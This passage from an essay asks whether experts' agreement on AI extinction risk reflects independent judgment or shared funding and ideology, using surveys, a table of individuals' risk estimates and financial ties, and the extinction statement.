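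Surveys can also over-represent people who are already interested in the subject. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard began, organizers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

AI models are an extreme case. Researchers put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models' answer was about 10%. These answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including, no doubt, articles about the survey. People are less uniform, but their opinions aren't fully independent either, because they read the same articles.

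Critics can therefore make a serious case that the agreement is narrower than it looks. A listener who hears concern from an executive, a nonprofit, a survey and an evaluator may not realize that these sources share donors, friends and a reading list. Kohout, who has built and researched AI, traces the warnings to ideologies that run through the technology world in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026). Someone who absorbed such an ideology could sincerely repeat its mistakes.

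The obvious reply is that donors often choose people who are already worried. Open Philanthropy didn't create Amodei's interest in the subject, which he was discussing with MIRI in 2013, and it didn't persuade Hinton to leave Google. Grace makes a similar point about her survey. She says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has no need to please anyone in particular, and much of the money went to the respondents. (This is reassuring about pressure from donors, though it also suggests how much money is available for this one question.)

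That reply is a good defense of individuals' sincerity but a weaker one of the agreement as a whole, because donors who fund only worried people still decide whose research gets finished and whose warnings reach the public. Someone who spent two years on the question and concluded that the risk was tiny would have had a harder time getting funding from them, though Nvidia or Andreessen could easily afford to fund that person.

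The members of this circle also argue with one another constantly, as Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz do with Anthropic, which suggests that they aren't merely following a leader. But they argue mainly about how large the danger is and what to do about it. Doubts about whether it exists at all come mostly from outsiders such as LeCun, and outsiders would be most likely to notice a mistake shared by the whole circle.

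### What they agree on

The estimates vary far too widely to count as agreement about the size of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected most of those below from other sources, and Kokotajlo's comes from Alexander.

| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Financial position |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Works at a nonprofit, sells a book on the danger |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | Runs a nonprofit, may hold OpenAI shares |
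| Paul Christiano | 46% | Left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | Owns much of an AI company |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Owns shares in Anthropic |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Professor, runs a nonprofit with donors who fear AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Retired from Google |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Runs an AI company |

The highest risk estimates come from people who don't sell AI models, while the sellers who warn of catastrophe give estimates in the middle. This is slight evidence against the idea that selling AI inflates the estimates. But a seller might well prefer a moderate number, high enough to impress and low enough not to frighten customers away. The people giving these estimates are also those whom journalists ask, not a representative sample, and they don't all define catastrophe the same way or consider the same time period.

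The definition of catastrophe can greatly change a survey's result. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so Amodei's swarm of agents could cause one without killing anyone.

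The extinction statement avoided these difficulties by leaving out any number. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement was meant to help. Signatories agreed only that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which most people would call a priority. Someone who put the risk at 1% could therefore sign as readily as someone who put it at 90%, and the two could still disagree about almost every law.

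People with fairly diverse incentives agree on that limited claim. Professors support it without owning a company, former employees have risked money for it, and Fight for the Future accepts that the technology is dangerous but wants to restrain the people who sell it. The executives' signatures add the least support, since several of them gain when investors hold similar beliefs. No single financial motive explains why everyone else agrees.

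The agreement does worse on Boaz Miller's other standards. People whose answers range from 0% to 100% are not applying shared standards of evidence, and their evidence isn't very varied. Most of the case for extinction still rests on a few arguments about how capable AI would pursue its goals, and the break-ins of 2026 support only part of that case. A better survey could measure how much this matters by asking researchers where they first encountered these arguments, whether they have ever changed their minds about them, and what they had seen when they did. If people who worked out their answer alone gave much the same numbers as people who had read the usual essays, critics would have much less reason to suspect that the agreement comes from a shared source.
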